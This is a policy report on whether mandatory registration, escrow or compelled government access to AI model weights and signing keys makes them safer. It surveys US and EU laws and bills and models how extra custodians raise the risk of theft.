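# Mandatory registration and escrow of AI model weights and signing keys: effects on security

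## What can an operator be made to register or hand over?

Mandatory registration and mandatory escrow give a government or a platform some control over a secret that belongs to someone else. Here the secrets are the weights of AI models and the private keys that produce digital signatures, and the operator is the company that holds such a secret and uses it in its business. In registration, the operator tells a central party that the secret exists and who has it, but does not hand it over. In escrow, also known as deposit, the operator gives a copy, or the means to rebuild one, to a depositary for release on stated conditions. The depositary may be a public agency, a platform or a private escrow agent. Whether compulsion makes a secret safer depends first on the kind of secret and on how much of it the operator has to give up.

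### Weights and signing keys

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, which is why anyone who has them can reuse or alter the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the storage needed for the most advanced models' weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now old, but they explain why someone would want to steal weights, which contain the result of all that spending and cost almost nothing to copy.

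An operator cannot lock the weights away, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour and the weights have to sit on many connected servers at once. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists the five settings in which RAND found that weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. An escrow law would therefore add another copy to those that already exist in several places. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, since moving terabytes out of a data centre is easier to notice than moving a short text.

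An authority can also ask for weights, because they are a file. A deposit law can cover weights and keys, but it covers little of the know-how behind a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

A signing key is tiny by comparison. It is the private key in a pair of related numbers. Its owner uses it to sign a message or a piece of software, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) rate a 256-bit (32-byte) key of one common type and a 3,072-bit (384-byte) key of another as about equally strong. More than two billion of the larger keys would fit in a terabyte.

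A key this small can stay inside one device for as long as it exists. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant machine that takes in a message and returns a signature, and it is designed to keep the key from leaving. Barker and Barker recommend keeping unencrypted private keys inside physically protected equipment of this sort, where people cannot see them. An operator ordered to deposit such a key would have to make an exception to the arrangement that protects it.

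### What theft, forgery and loss each damage

US federal law divides information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines a failure of each. Confidentiality fails when someone discloses information without authority. Integrity fails when someone changes or destroys information without authority. The legal definition of integrity also covers authenticity, meaning that the information comes from its apparent source. Availability fails when people entitled to use the information cannot access it.

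Theft of weights or of a key damages confidentiality. The owner may never find out, because the original stays in place, a point the trade publication SecurityWeek makes about weights. Barker and Barker regard an undetected compromise as the worst kind for keys. Forgery damages integrity. It usually begins with the theft of a signing key, after which nobody can trust that key's signatures. Tampering with weights also damages integrity. SecurityWeek gives the example of an intruder who disrupts a factory's production by altering a model, without stealing anything. Loss damages availability, as when a device holding the only copy of a key fails.

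Depositing weights or keys in escrow creates another copy, which protects against loss but can also be stolen. For weights, the gain in availability is probably small as long as the operator stays in business, because it already keeps several copies for its own use.

The depositary also needs stronger security if it accepts more sensitive material. Under the NIST standard, a federal information system takes the highest rating of anything stored on it. A registry of company names might need only modest protection, but if the agency put one set of dangerous weights on the same system, the whole system would need the same level of protection as the weights.

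### A ladder of obligations

An authority can ask for much less than the secret itself. The table runs from the lightest demand to the heaviest.

| Obligation | What the central party then has | What a break-in there gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name | Contact details | A list of targets |
| Facts about the model | Size, training data, computing power, security measures | Commercial information and help in planning a theft elsewhere |
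| Fingerprint or public key | A value that identifies the secret | Nothing usable from reading it; a chance to impersonate from altering it |
| Custody rule | At most, reports on how the operator stores the secret | Possibly a description of the defences |
| Compelled access | A right, and often a working route, to use or inspect the secret | Whatever that route allows |
| Share of the secret | One fragment | Nothing from that fragment alone, in a sound scheme |
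| Whole secret | A full copy | Everything a theft from the operator would give |

Existing registers mostly fall near the top of the table. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) described the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems as mainly a contact directory. They proposed a fuller register for the most advanced models, recording the number of parameters, the computing power and data used in training, the hardware, a high-level account of the architecture and a description of the security around the model's key components. They also warned that such a register can hold sensitive material, and recommended collecting only the information its purpose requires.

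That restraint matters because a register could help a thief. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure fixed before training begins, and enough computing power to run the model. A register with full architectural detail would supply the architecture, and one with a detailed account of an operator's defences would help a thief get past them.

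A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. It is useful because, according to Barker and Barker, nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given hash or find two files with the same hash. An operator can thus register the hash of its weights without disclosing anything about their values. If a suspicious file turns up later, an investigator can compute its hash and compare it with the registered one. This method recognises only exact copies, so the file will no longer match if a thief changes a single weight.

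Public keys are safe to register because their owners mean them to be public. The danger is that an intruder could replace a company's public key in the register with his own. He could then sign as that company, and everyone who consults the register would accept the signature. A central party that registers only public keys has no secrets to keep, but it has to protect its records from alteration.

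A custody rule is a legal or contractual duty on how the operator itself stores the secret. Illinois has enacted one for weights. Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Such a rule may burden an operator far more than a registry entry does, yet it can leave less centrally held information for an attacker to find than a detailed register of facts would.

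Compelled access is a duty to let an authority use, inspect or obtain the secret on request, without a standing deposit. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a current example, US Senate bill S.5061, which would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them. "Access" can mean several things. If it means an account, an attacker who steals the agency's credentials can query the model for as long as they work, and might use the answers for distillation, which is the training of a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If it means permission to read the model's files, the attacker can copy the weights.

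On the last two rungs, the operator gives up part or all of the secret. Threshold sharing divides it among several holders, and a set number of them must combine their fragments to rebuild it. A full deposit makes the depositary as attractive a target as the operator. Weights also allow an intermediate form, in which the operator stores them encrypted, deposits the decryption key and keeps the file, so that a thief would have to steal from both places.

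### What a copy can do, and whether the owner can replace it

Arguments about escrow often run together decryption keys, signing keys and weights. A stolen copy does something different in each case.

A thief who steals a decryption key can read messages encrypted for that key. Barker and Barker note that these can include messages sent before the theft as well as after it. A stolen signing key lets the thief forge signatures, and if it belongs to a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for other parties' public keys, he can create false certificates and impersonate parties whose own keys were never stolen.

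Barker and Barker's NIST draft permits organisations to archive decryption keys, either themselves or with a trusted third party, for as long as data encrypted under those keys remains, because losing the key means losing the data. It rules out archiving private signing keys. A company that loses one can generate a new pair, and the old public key still verifies the old signatures, while a second copy of the private key puts in doubt who really signed. The draft does allow backups in exceptional cases, such as a certification authority that could not distribute a replacement in time. But the usual reason for leaving a spare key with someone else mostly doesn't apply to signing keys.

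Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the operator's monitoring, which stays on the operator's servers. RAND judged abuse without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights. Training can build refusals into the weights, but Özcan and colleagues explain that further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them at little cost. A thief needs little besides the weights to run a model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that any company with servers can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and offer them to customers.

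These secrets also differ in whether the owner can recover from a theft. The owner of a stolen signing key can report the compromise, and the certification authority then adds the certificate to a public list of revoked ones, so that software that consults the list stops accepting the key. A key at the root of a whole system can also be replaced, but every participant has to install the replacement, which Barker and Barker warn typically involves expensive physical procedures. Recovery is only partial for a decryption key, because a new key protects new messages but not old ones that the thief has already collected.

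Stolen weights cannot be recalled, because a thief's computer does not have to check a revocation list before it runs the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and a private theft is no easier to undo. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The owner can train a successor, but the stolen model still works and can do the same harm as on the day it was taken. Its commercial value does fall as rivals catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, which roughly indicates how long a stolen model then kept its lead. A depositary can help to limit the damage after losing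 a signing key, but it can do very little after losing weights.

### Voluntary custody and the right comparison

Under voluntary custody, the operator is free to decide where to store the secret and who else may hold a copy. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports one example, the Weight Custody Manifest, published by the security company OPAQUE. The developer sends an encrypted model to a customer's data centre, where the customer's machine must prove which hardware and software it is running. A key broker releases the decryption key only if the proof meets conditions the developer has signed. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real processors. The public test suite is weaker evidence because it checks the logic against made-up credentials. As with any signing key, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted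 the key from the hardware. From 2027, by contrast with this voluntary scheme, the Illinois act will require covered developers to protect their weights.

Neither scheme obliges anyone to deposit a copy, so compulsory deposit needs to be compared both with voluntary custody and with a compulsory custody rule that involves no deposit. Suppose a law orders developers to encrypt their weights, restrict which employees can reach them and lodge a copy with an agency, and thefts then fall. The encryption and staff limits could account for the whole improvement, and a custody rule would have required both without creating the extra copy. If the only comparison were with voluntary custody, the deposit would get credit for protection that came from the other two measures.

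## What do current laws and bills require?

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to deposit their models' weights with a government or anyone else. Courts and investigators can obtain weights through ordinary warrants and subpoenas, but only for individual cases. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes closest to compulsory deposit. The bill would let the Energy Department demand weights from developers of very large models. A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would register developers and give outside auditors access to their systems.

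American officials already test unreleased models, but only by agreement with the developers. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) calls for one such arrangement, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs another. The table places these measures on the ladder of obligations, together with a California statute, the EU's AI Act and the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024. All of them concern AI models, and none calls for registering or handing over signing keys.

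| Measure and status | Rung | Who does what | What changes hands | Penalty | Recipient's duty to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, registration (bill) | Operator's name | Large developers file a statement every year | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | $10,000 a day | Keep contact details off the published list |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry (proposal) | Facts about the model | Developers file before public release | Technical and safety information | A percentage of annual turnover | Keep the registry confidential and secure, within practical limits |
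| California's SB 53 (in force) | Custody rule | Large developers publish and follow a plan that covers the security of weights | The plan | Up to $1 million per violation | None for weights, because the state receives none |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Access by agreement | Developers may offer certain models for up to 30 days | "Access", undefined | None in the order | "Appropriate" security terms, left to a later framework |
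| CAISI agreements (in force, voluntary) | Access by agreement | Five companies submit models for testing | Models, some without safeguards; form of access not announced | None announced | Not announced |
| FRONTIER Act, audits (bill) | Compelled access | Large developers open records and systems to an auditor | Inspection, on the developer's premises if it insists | Up to $1 million a day | Follow the developer's security rules |
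| EU AI Act, Articles 78 and 92 (in force) | Compelled access | Providers of general-purpose models give access on request | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Adequate cybersecurity; deletion after use |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Compelled access, up to the whole secret | Developers supply material on request | Code, training data, weights | At least $1 million a day | None in the bill |

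### S. 2938 and the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Energy Secretary could propose another definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. A company would count as a developer, and have a developer's duties, once it took steps to start a training run.

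A U.S. Senate bill would require developers to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and supply the material it needs. That material may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. The department could therefore hold everything that RAND says a thief needs to run the model, except the computers.

The bill belongs with compelled access on the ladder because developers would hand over material only when asked. But once the department received the weights, it would have a full copy, and a break-in there would do the same damage as one at an escrow agent.

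The department may request only what is "necessary" to carry out the programme, so how often it would ask for weights depends on how that word is interpreted. A developer could argue that officials can run most tests through an ordinary account. That argument is weak for some tests. The bill requires the department to use teams of testers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, and such an actor who has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing for that requires either the weights or a service that lets testers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines. The bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over which of the two is enough.

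A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit, or at least $365 million over a year. The bill also bans anyone who has not complied from deploying the model, which means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody and includes publishing the weights. A company that kept a model for internal use would avoid the ban on deployment but apparently not the duty to supply material.

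The bill does not specify how the department must protect what it receives, where it may store weights, which staff may access them, or whether it must return or destroy them after a test. If someone stole weights from the department, the bill would not require the department to tell the developer. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would happen to any remaining copies.

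The bill sets no explicit security standard, though it describes the testing as "classified". The government's rules for handling secrets would therefore apply during the tests, but the bill does not require the department to classify the weights or to keep them only on classified systems. It also tells the department to arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible, which could give more parties copies of the weights. Other federal rules would still apply. On an unclassified system, for instance, the NIST standard described earlier would require protection that matches the sensitivity of the weights. But a later official could loosen an agency's internal arrangements far more easily than a duty set by statute.

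The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The European comparison

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating EU-wide risks. To do this, the Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline.

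Article 92 of the EU AI Act names source code but not weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers inspecting or even copying the weights, while a provider could reply that the drafters would have named weights if they had meant to include them. Under either reading, the Commission gets access for a particular evaluation and has no power to build a permanent store of weights.

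Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures in place, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The article sets no technical level for security, so what counts as "adequate" is unclear until the measures are compared with a particular kind of attacker. The deletion duty is probably the most useful part for weights, since it shortens the time during which a second copy exists. S. 2938 also has a necessity test, but it has no equivalent security or deletion duties.

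### Access by agreement in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can let the government examine "covered frontier models". Coverage depends on a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, measured by classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. S. 2938 instead sets its threshold by the amount of computing power used in training, which developers can calculate themselves.

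Under the order, a developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later. According to the Federal Register text, the access is subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Neither S. 2938 nor the EU's Article 78 mentions insider risk by name.

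The order does not mention weights or define "access". A developer could satisfy it by giving the government an account on the developer's servers or by installing the model on government machines. The framework should settle the question, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who can see it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the security terms the order promises are any good.

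The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that federal systems would collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats, which malicious actors might target. This risk exists even if developers hand over no weights. The briefing also warns that developers who take part may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. The answers would help a thief who later obtained the weights. The briefing also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs security agencies to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI through shared information, joint testing and technical support. Such help can strengthen a developer's own security without creating another copy of the weights.

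Whether the framework is voluntary in practice is disputed. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing has since been imposed in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and widened access only after the administration agreed. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes this administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions, so the two pieces are one person's view. The episodes are good evidence that the government can influence when a model is released, but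 they do not show that it has used the same pressure to obtain weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American laboratories were then giving the centre early access. By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

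CAISI has not said in its announcement whether developers give it model weights. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. An attacker who stole an evaluator's login would get more dangerous answers than a paying customer could, even without the weights. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If the model runs on computers cut off from the internet, those computers need a copy of the weights, which would then sit inside a government or contractor facility. A secure link to the developer's own servers would avoid this.

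Tom's Hardware noted that the centre had no permanent standing in law and that draft bills to provide it had not passed. The agreements therefore have to provide most of the specific protection for whatever the centre receives. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of what is apparently the same body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that agreed to share a model with a technical agency might not have expected this change.

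Other governments also want to test models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request that developers withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Each government given access to a model adds another set of credentials that an attacker could steal, or another copy of the weights if it receives them.

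S. 5061, the Senate bill that would require access for the National Security Agency, would make part of this voluntary practice mandatory.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. It has the same threshold as S. 2938, 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties depend on the size of the company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

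The U.S. House of Representatives text does not expressly require anyone to give the government model weights. Its registration clause covers large developers rather than individual models. A large developer would file its names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact with the Commerce Department, which would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Without a current statement, the company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A breach of the register would expose the company's ownership and contact details.

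A separate clause on custody would require every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan that covers, among other things, how it protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers would write their own plans, but the bill orders a Commerce Department official to issue minimum requirements within 180 days for everything the plans must cover, including the security of weights. The bill could therefore produce a federal standard for storing weights while leaving the weights with developers.

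Developers would also have to tell the government about unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or their unauthorised removal. Either counts as a "critical safety incident", and the developer would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to believe it had happened. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to report it to the police within 24 hours.

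An outside auditor would check every year whether a large developer follows its own plan, and a licensed outside verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's plan is good enough. The auditor could see all the records and systems that the work reasonably requires, but the developer could forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything and could require the review to take place on its premises. The auditor could therefore examine the security around the weights without anyone making another copy of them.

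The terms for verification organisations are looser. The developer may impose "reasonable" security rules on them, but these must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the bill does not repeat the explicit right to forbid copying. Weights are surely a trade secret, so a ban on copying them would probably be allowed. However, the organisation must keep the materials that support its report for at least five years, and two federal officials may see them on request. If the organisation copied the weights to support its findings, it might have to keep the copy for that long and let the officials see it. A sentence excluding weights from the supporting materials would remove this doubt.

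The House bill has better rules for protecting reports than S. 2938 has for protecting weights. It would require the Commerce Department to restrict incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to know, guard them against unauthorised access, and write rules for submitting assessments securely. The bill would also exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests.

An emergency power could also affect custody. If the Commerce Secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, and he could make the restriction depend on whether particular security measures were missing. A developer that protected a dangerous model poorly might have to improve its security before resuming work. The penalty for violating such an order would be up to $10 million a day.

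The House text has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version on 19 November. The full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It also notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes her version the likelier starting point in the new year.

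### What the states require, and whether Congress would let them

The binding American rules on weights are state laws, and they leave the weights with the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The House bill's custody clause closely resembles this requirement. From 2027, the Illinois act described earlier goes further by requiring the safeguards themselves. A company could comply with the California law by following a modest plan, so the Illinois act will probably have more effect on a developer with weak security.

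The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing clause expressly covers any state requirement to provide access to model weights for an assessment, so a state could not have passed its own version of S. 2938. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The text may not go quite that far, because a simple duty to store weights securely is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Illinois could argue that this part of its law survives.

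Trahan's outline would turn the ban into a floor, leaving in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state custody rule that requires stronger security would fairly clearly qualify. It is much less clear whether a state law requiring a copy of the weights would qualify, because the state would argue that inspecting them protects the public and the developer would argue that the extra copy endangers it. A court would have to decide unless the final text answers the question.

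### Registries of developers and registries of models

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to register once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened a registration portal in November 2026. Like the House bill's register, New York's identifies companies and does not hold their models.

China's filings contain more about the technology. Under rules from 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must give the internet regulator their name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment. Since 2023, public generative AI services with the same kind of influence have also had to carry out a security assessment. The filing rules do not list model weights among the required items.

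The most detailed plan for a register of models is still McKernon and colleagues'. A developer would file the technical facts listed earlier and the results of its own tests, and would state what the model does, whether its weights are public, and how it monitors the model after release. It would file before releasing the model to the public, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. To save work, it could register models in families and keep full details only for the most capable member on each measure.

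The list does not include the weights. The proposal also leaves out licensing and mandatory standards, so a developer would report its security without having to reach any particular level. McKernon and colleagues chose this to keep the burden low, but a regulator that learned a company protects its weights badly would need another law to make it improve. Their survey of registers includes a stronger one, the US Federal Select Agent program. Under that program, laboratories that handle certain dangerous substances keep them on site but disclose who has access and how they carry out security measures, and the government confirms this through inspections and background checks. A register of AI developers could work the same way if Congress gave it inspectors.

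Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. Businesses could use only registered frontier models and would have to verify that a model is registered. A developer that failed to register would lose these customers and face a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover. This approach is cheaper for the government than searching for unregistered models itself, and it reaches foreign developers that sell to domestic companies. It does little to constrain a company that builds a model only for its own use, because the duty to register applies before public deployment and there are no customers to check.

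Finding a model's name in the registry also wouldn't show a customer that the model being used is the one registered under that name. To confirm that, the customer would need something like a registered fingerprint and a copy of the weights to compare with it. Most customers use closed models over the internet and never receive the weights, so they would have to rely on the developer's word. The check would work best for open-weight models, where theft of the weights is no longer a concern.

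## How does a second custodian change the chance of theft?

If the Energy Department obtained a developer's weights under S. 2938, two organisations would hold them, and a thief would need to get past only one. The calculations that follow show how much this adds to the risk, using illustrative probabilities that do not describe any real developer or agency.

### One secret with two holders

Let p be the chance that a thief gets the secret from the operator within a year, counting every copy the operator keeps. Let q be the chance that a thief gets it from the depositary in the same year. Suppose the two are independent, meaning that a theft from one organisation makes a theft from the other neither more nor less likely. The secret then stays safe only if both organisations protect it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance of theft is what remains:

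1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q(1 − p)

The added risk, q(1 − p), is above zero unless the depositary is perfectly secure or the operator is certain to have the secret stolen anyway. A deposit therefore raises the chance of theft even when the depositary is much more secure than the operator. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.01, the yearly chance rises from 5% to 5.95%. Over ten years at the same rates, it rises from about 40% to 46%. A theft of weights in any of those years is permanent.

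Each further custodian adds to the risk. If a developer had to give copies to five agencies or auditors, each with a q of 0.01, its yearly chance of theft would reach 9.7%, almost twice the original figure. Shorter deposits reduce the added risk. If the danger is steady through the year, a custodian that deletes the weights after 30 days has about a 0.08% chance of leaking them, compared with 1% for a full year. A duty to delete, like the one in the EU's Article 78, can therefore remove most of the added risk, unless the developer keeps sending new models.

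Hackers account for only part of q. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to recover cryptographic keys, lists other weak points in institutional custody, including backups, the credentials for hardware security modules, and officers who collude or act under coercion. Requiring two officers to approve every release does not help if both take part in the theft.

### When the deposit replaces the operator's copy

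If the operator instead gives up its own copy, only the depositary can leak the secret. The chance of theft is then q, so the transfer helps whenever q is below p. In the example, the chance of theft would fall from 5% to 1%. A developer could do this with a retired model by depositing the weights and deleting all its own copies.

It cannot do this with a model that customers are using. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashBoot* that a service cannot start answering until all the weights are in the processors' memory, and that it loads further copies when demand rises or a machine fails. One of the models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes up 805 gigabytes in storage. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that loaded weights stay in memory for long periods, often on rented processors in another company's data centre.

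Encrypting the weights does not solve this problem, because the processors need them in usable form whenever the model is running, and a thief could still try to take them from there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which the company stores its weights encrypted and a small trusted program decrypts them on the server that runs the model. As in the Weight Custody Manifest, a key server checks the machine before releasing the decryption key. An outside depositary could operate the key server, and Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements of that kind.

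The depositary could instead run the model for all the operator's customers. It would then need the same fleet of connected servers as the operator, so its q would be higher than if it only stored the model.

### Five developers and one depositary

Suppose five developers each have a p of 0.05, and the law requires them to deposit their weights with the same agency, which has a q of 0.01. Anyone who breaks into the agency takes all five models. The table compares this with no deposit at all and with five separate depositaries, each also with a q of 0.01.

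| | No deposit | Five separate depositaries | One shared depositary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models stolen per year | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance that thieves get at least one | 22.6% | 26.4% | 23.4% |
| Chance that thieves get all five | 3 in 10 million | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

The average number of models stolen per year rises by only about 0.05, or one extra model every 21 years. The chance of losing all five models in the same year rises about 32,000-fold, because thieves can take them all by breaching the agency once instead of breaching five companies separately.

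The example keeps q at 0.01 however many developers take part, which probably understates the chance of theft from the agency. A thief has reason to spend more on an attempt that could yield five models than on one that could yield a single model.

Bitcoin exchanges offer some evidence for this, since they hold the keys to many customers' money. CoinDesk's *45 percent of bitcoin exchanges fail study finds* reports research by Moore and Christin, who found that busier exchanges were less likely to close but more likely to suffer a breach, which they explained by saying that high volume makes an exchange a more valuable target. D Magazine gives their estimates of the chance of a breach as 20% for an exchange handling 275 bitcoins a day and 70% for one handling 5,570, so about twenty times the trade went with three and a half times the risk. The study covered only 40 exchanges and measured daily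 trade, which is a rough guide to how much an exchange held. Its percentages also apparently cover more than a single year, so they support the direction of the effect but give no value for q.

The chance of theft depends on a custodian's defences as well as the value of what it holds. Silicon Republic's *33pc of all bitcoin exchanges were hacked between 2009 and 2015* reports that hackers breached a third of the exchanges in that period but only 67 of 6,000 American banks, about 1%. The two counts may define a breach differently, but a gap that wide suggests that a valuable store can be hard to rob.

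If q grows with the number of deposits, the number of added thefts grows faster than the number of deposits. Suppose each model the agency holds adds 0.002 to q. With five models, q is 0.01 and the agency adds an average of 0.0475 thefts a year. With ten models, q is 0.02 and the agency adds 0.19, four times as many. A small developer would also face attackers who targeted the agency for a larger competitor's model and would otherwise have ignored the small developer's.

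### When a deposit scheme still reduces theft

A law could pair the deposit with a custody rule that forces operators to store their own copies better. Suppose the rule cuts the operator's risk from p₀ to p₁. The combined scheme beats having no scheme if

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − q) < p₀

which rearranges to

q < (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁).

If the rule cuts the operator's risk from 0.10 to 0.04, the total risk falls only if the depositary's risk, q, is below 0.06/0.96, or 0.0625. If the depositary is an agency with a q of 0.01, the total risk falls from 0.10 to 0.0496.

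The limit is much stricter for an operator that already protects its secret well, because the rule can reduce its risk by less. If the rule cuts that risk from 0.02 to 0.01, the depositary's q has to be below about 0.0101 for the total risk to fall. A depositary with a q of 0.02 would therefore make the careless operator safer and the careful one less safe.

The custody rule alone always protects better against theft than the rule combined with the deposit. The rule alone leaves a risk of p₁, and adding the deposit raises it to p₁ + q(1 − p₁). With the first set of numbers, the risk rises from 4% to 4.96%. A government that cares only about theft should impose the rule without the deposit.

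The agency cannot tell from a copy of the weights how the operator stores the original. It needs to inspect the operator's systems, which the FRONTIER Act's auditors could do without taking a copy. This weakens an argument that supporters of a deposit could make, that operators will ignore a custody rule unless someone checks on them. On that argument, if the rule alone cut the risk only to 0.07 and the rule with a deposit cut it to 0.04, the deposit would reduce theft as long as q was below about 0.031.

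### The opposite risk, permanent loss

A second copy helps protect against losing the secret. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of secret sharing, wrote in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement, but a single accident can destroy it. Each additional copy, however, gives an attacker another chance. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes the two extremes. If the owner keeps several identical copies, the secret survives as long as one remains, but a thief needs only one. If the owner splits the secret into pieces that are all needed to rebuild it, a thief has to collect every piece, but the loss of any piece destroys the secret.

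In the next table, each copy or piece has a 1% yearly chance of theft and a 1% yearly chance of loss, all independent of one another.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Two identical copies | 1.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four identical copies | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Two pieces, both needed | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |

Threshold sharing lies between the extremes and can reduce both risks at once.

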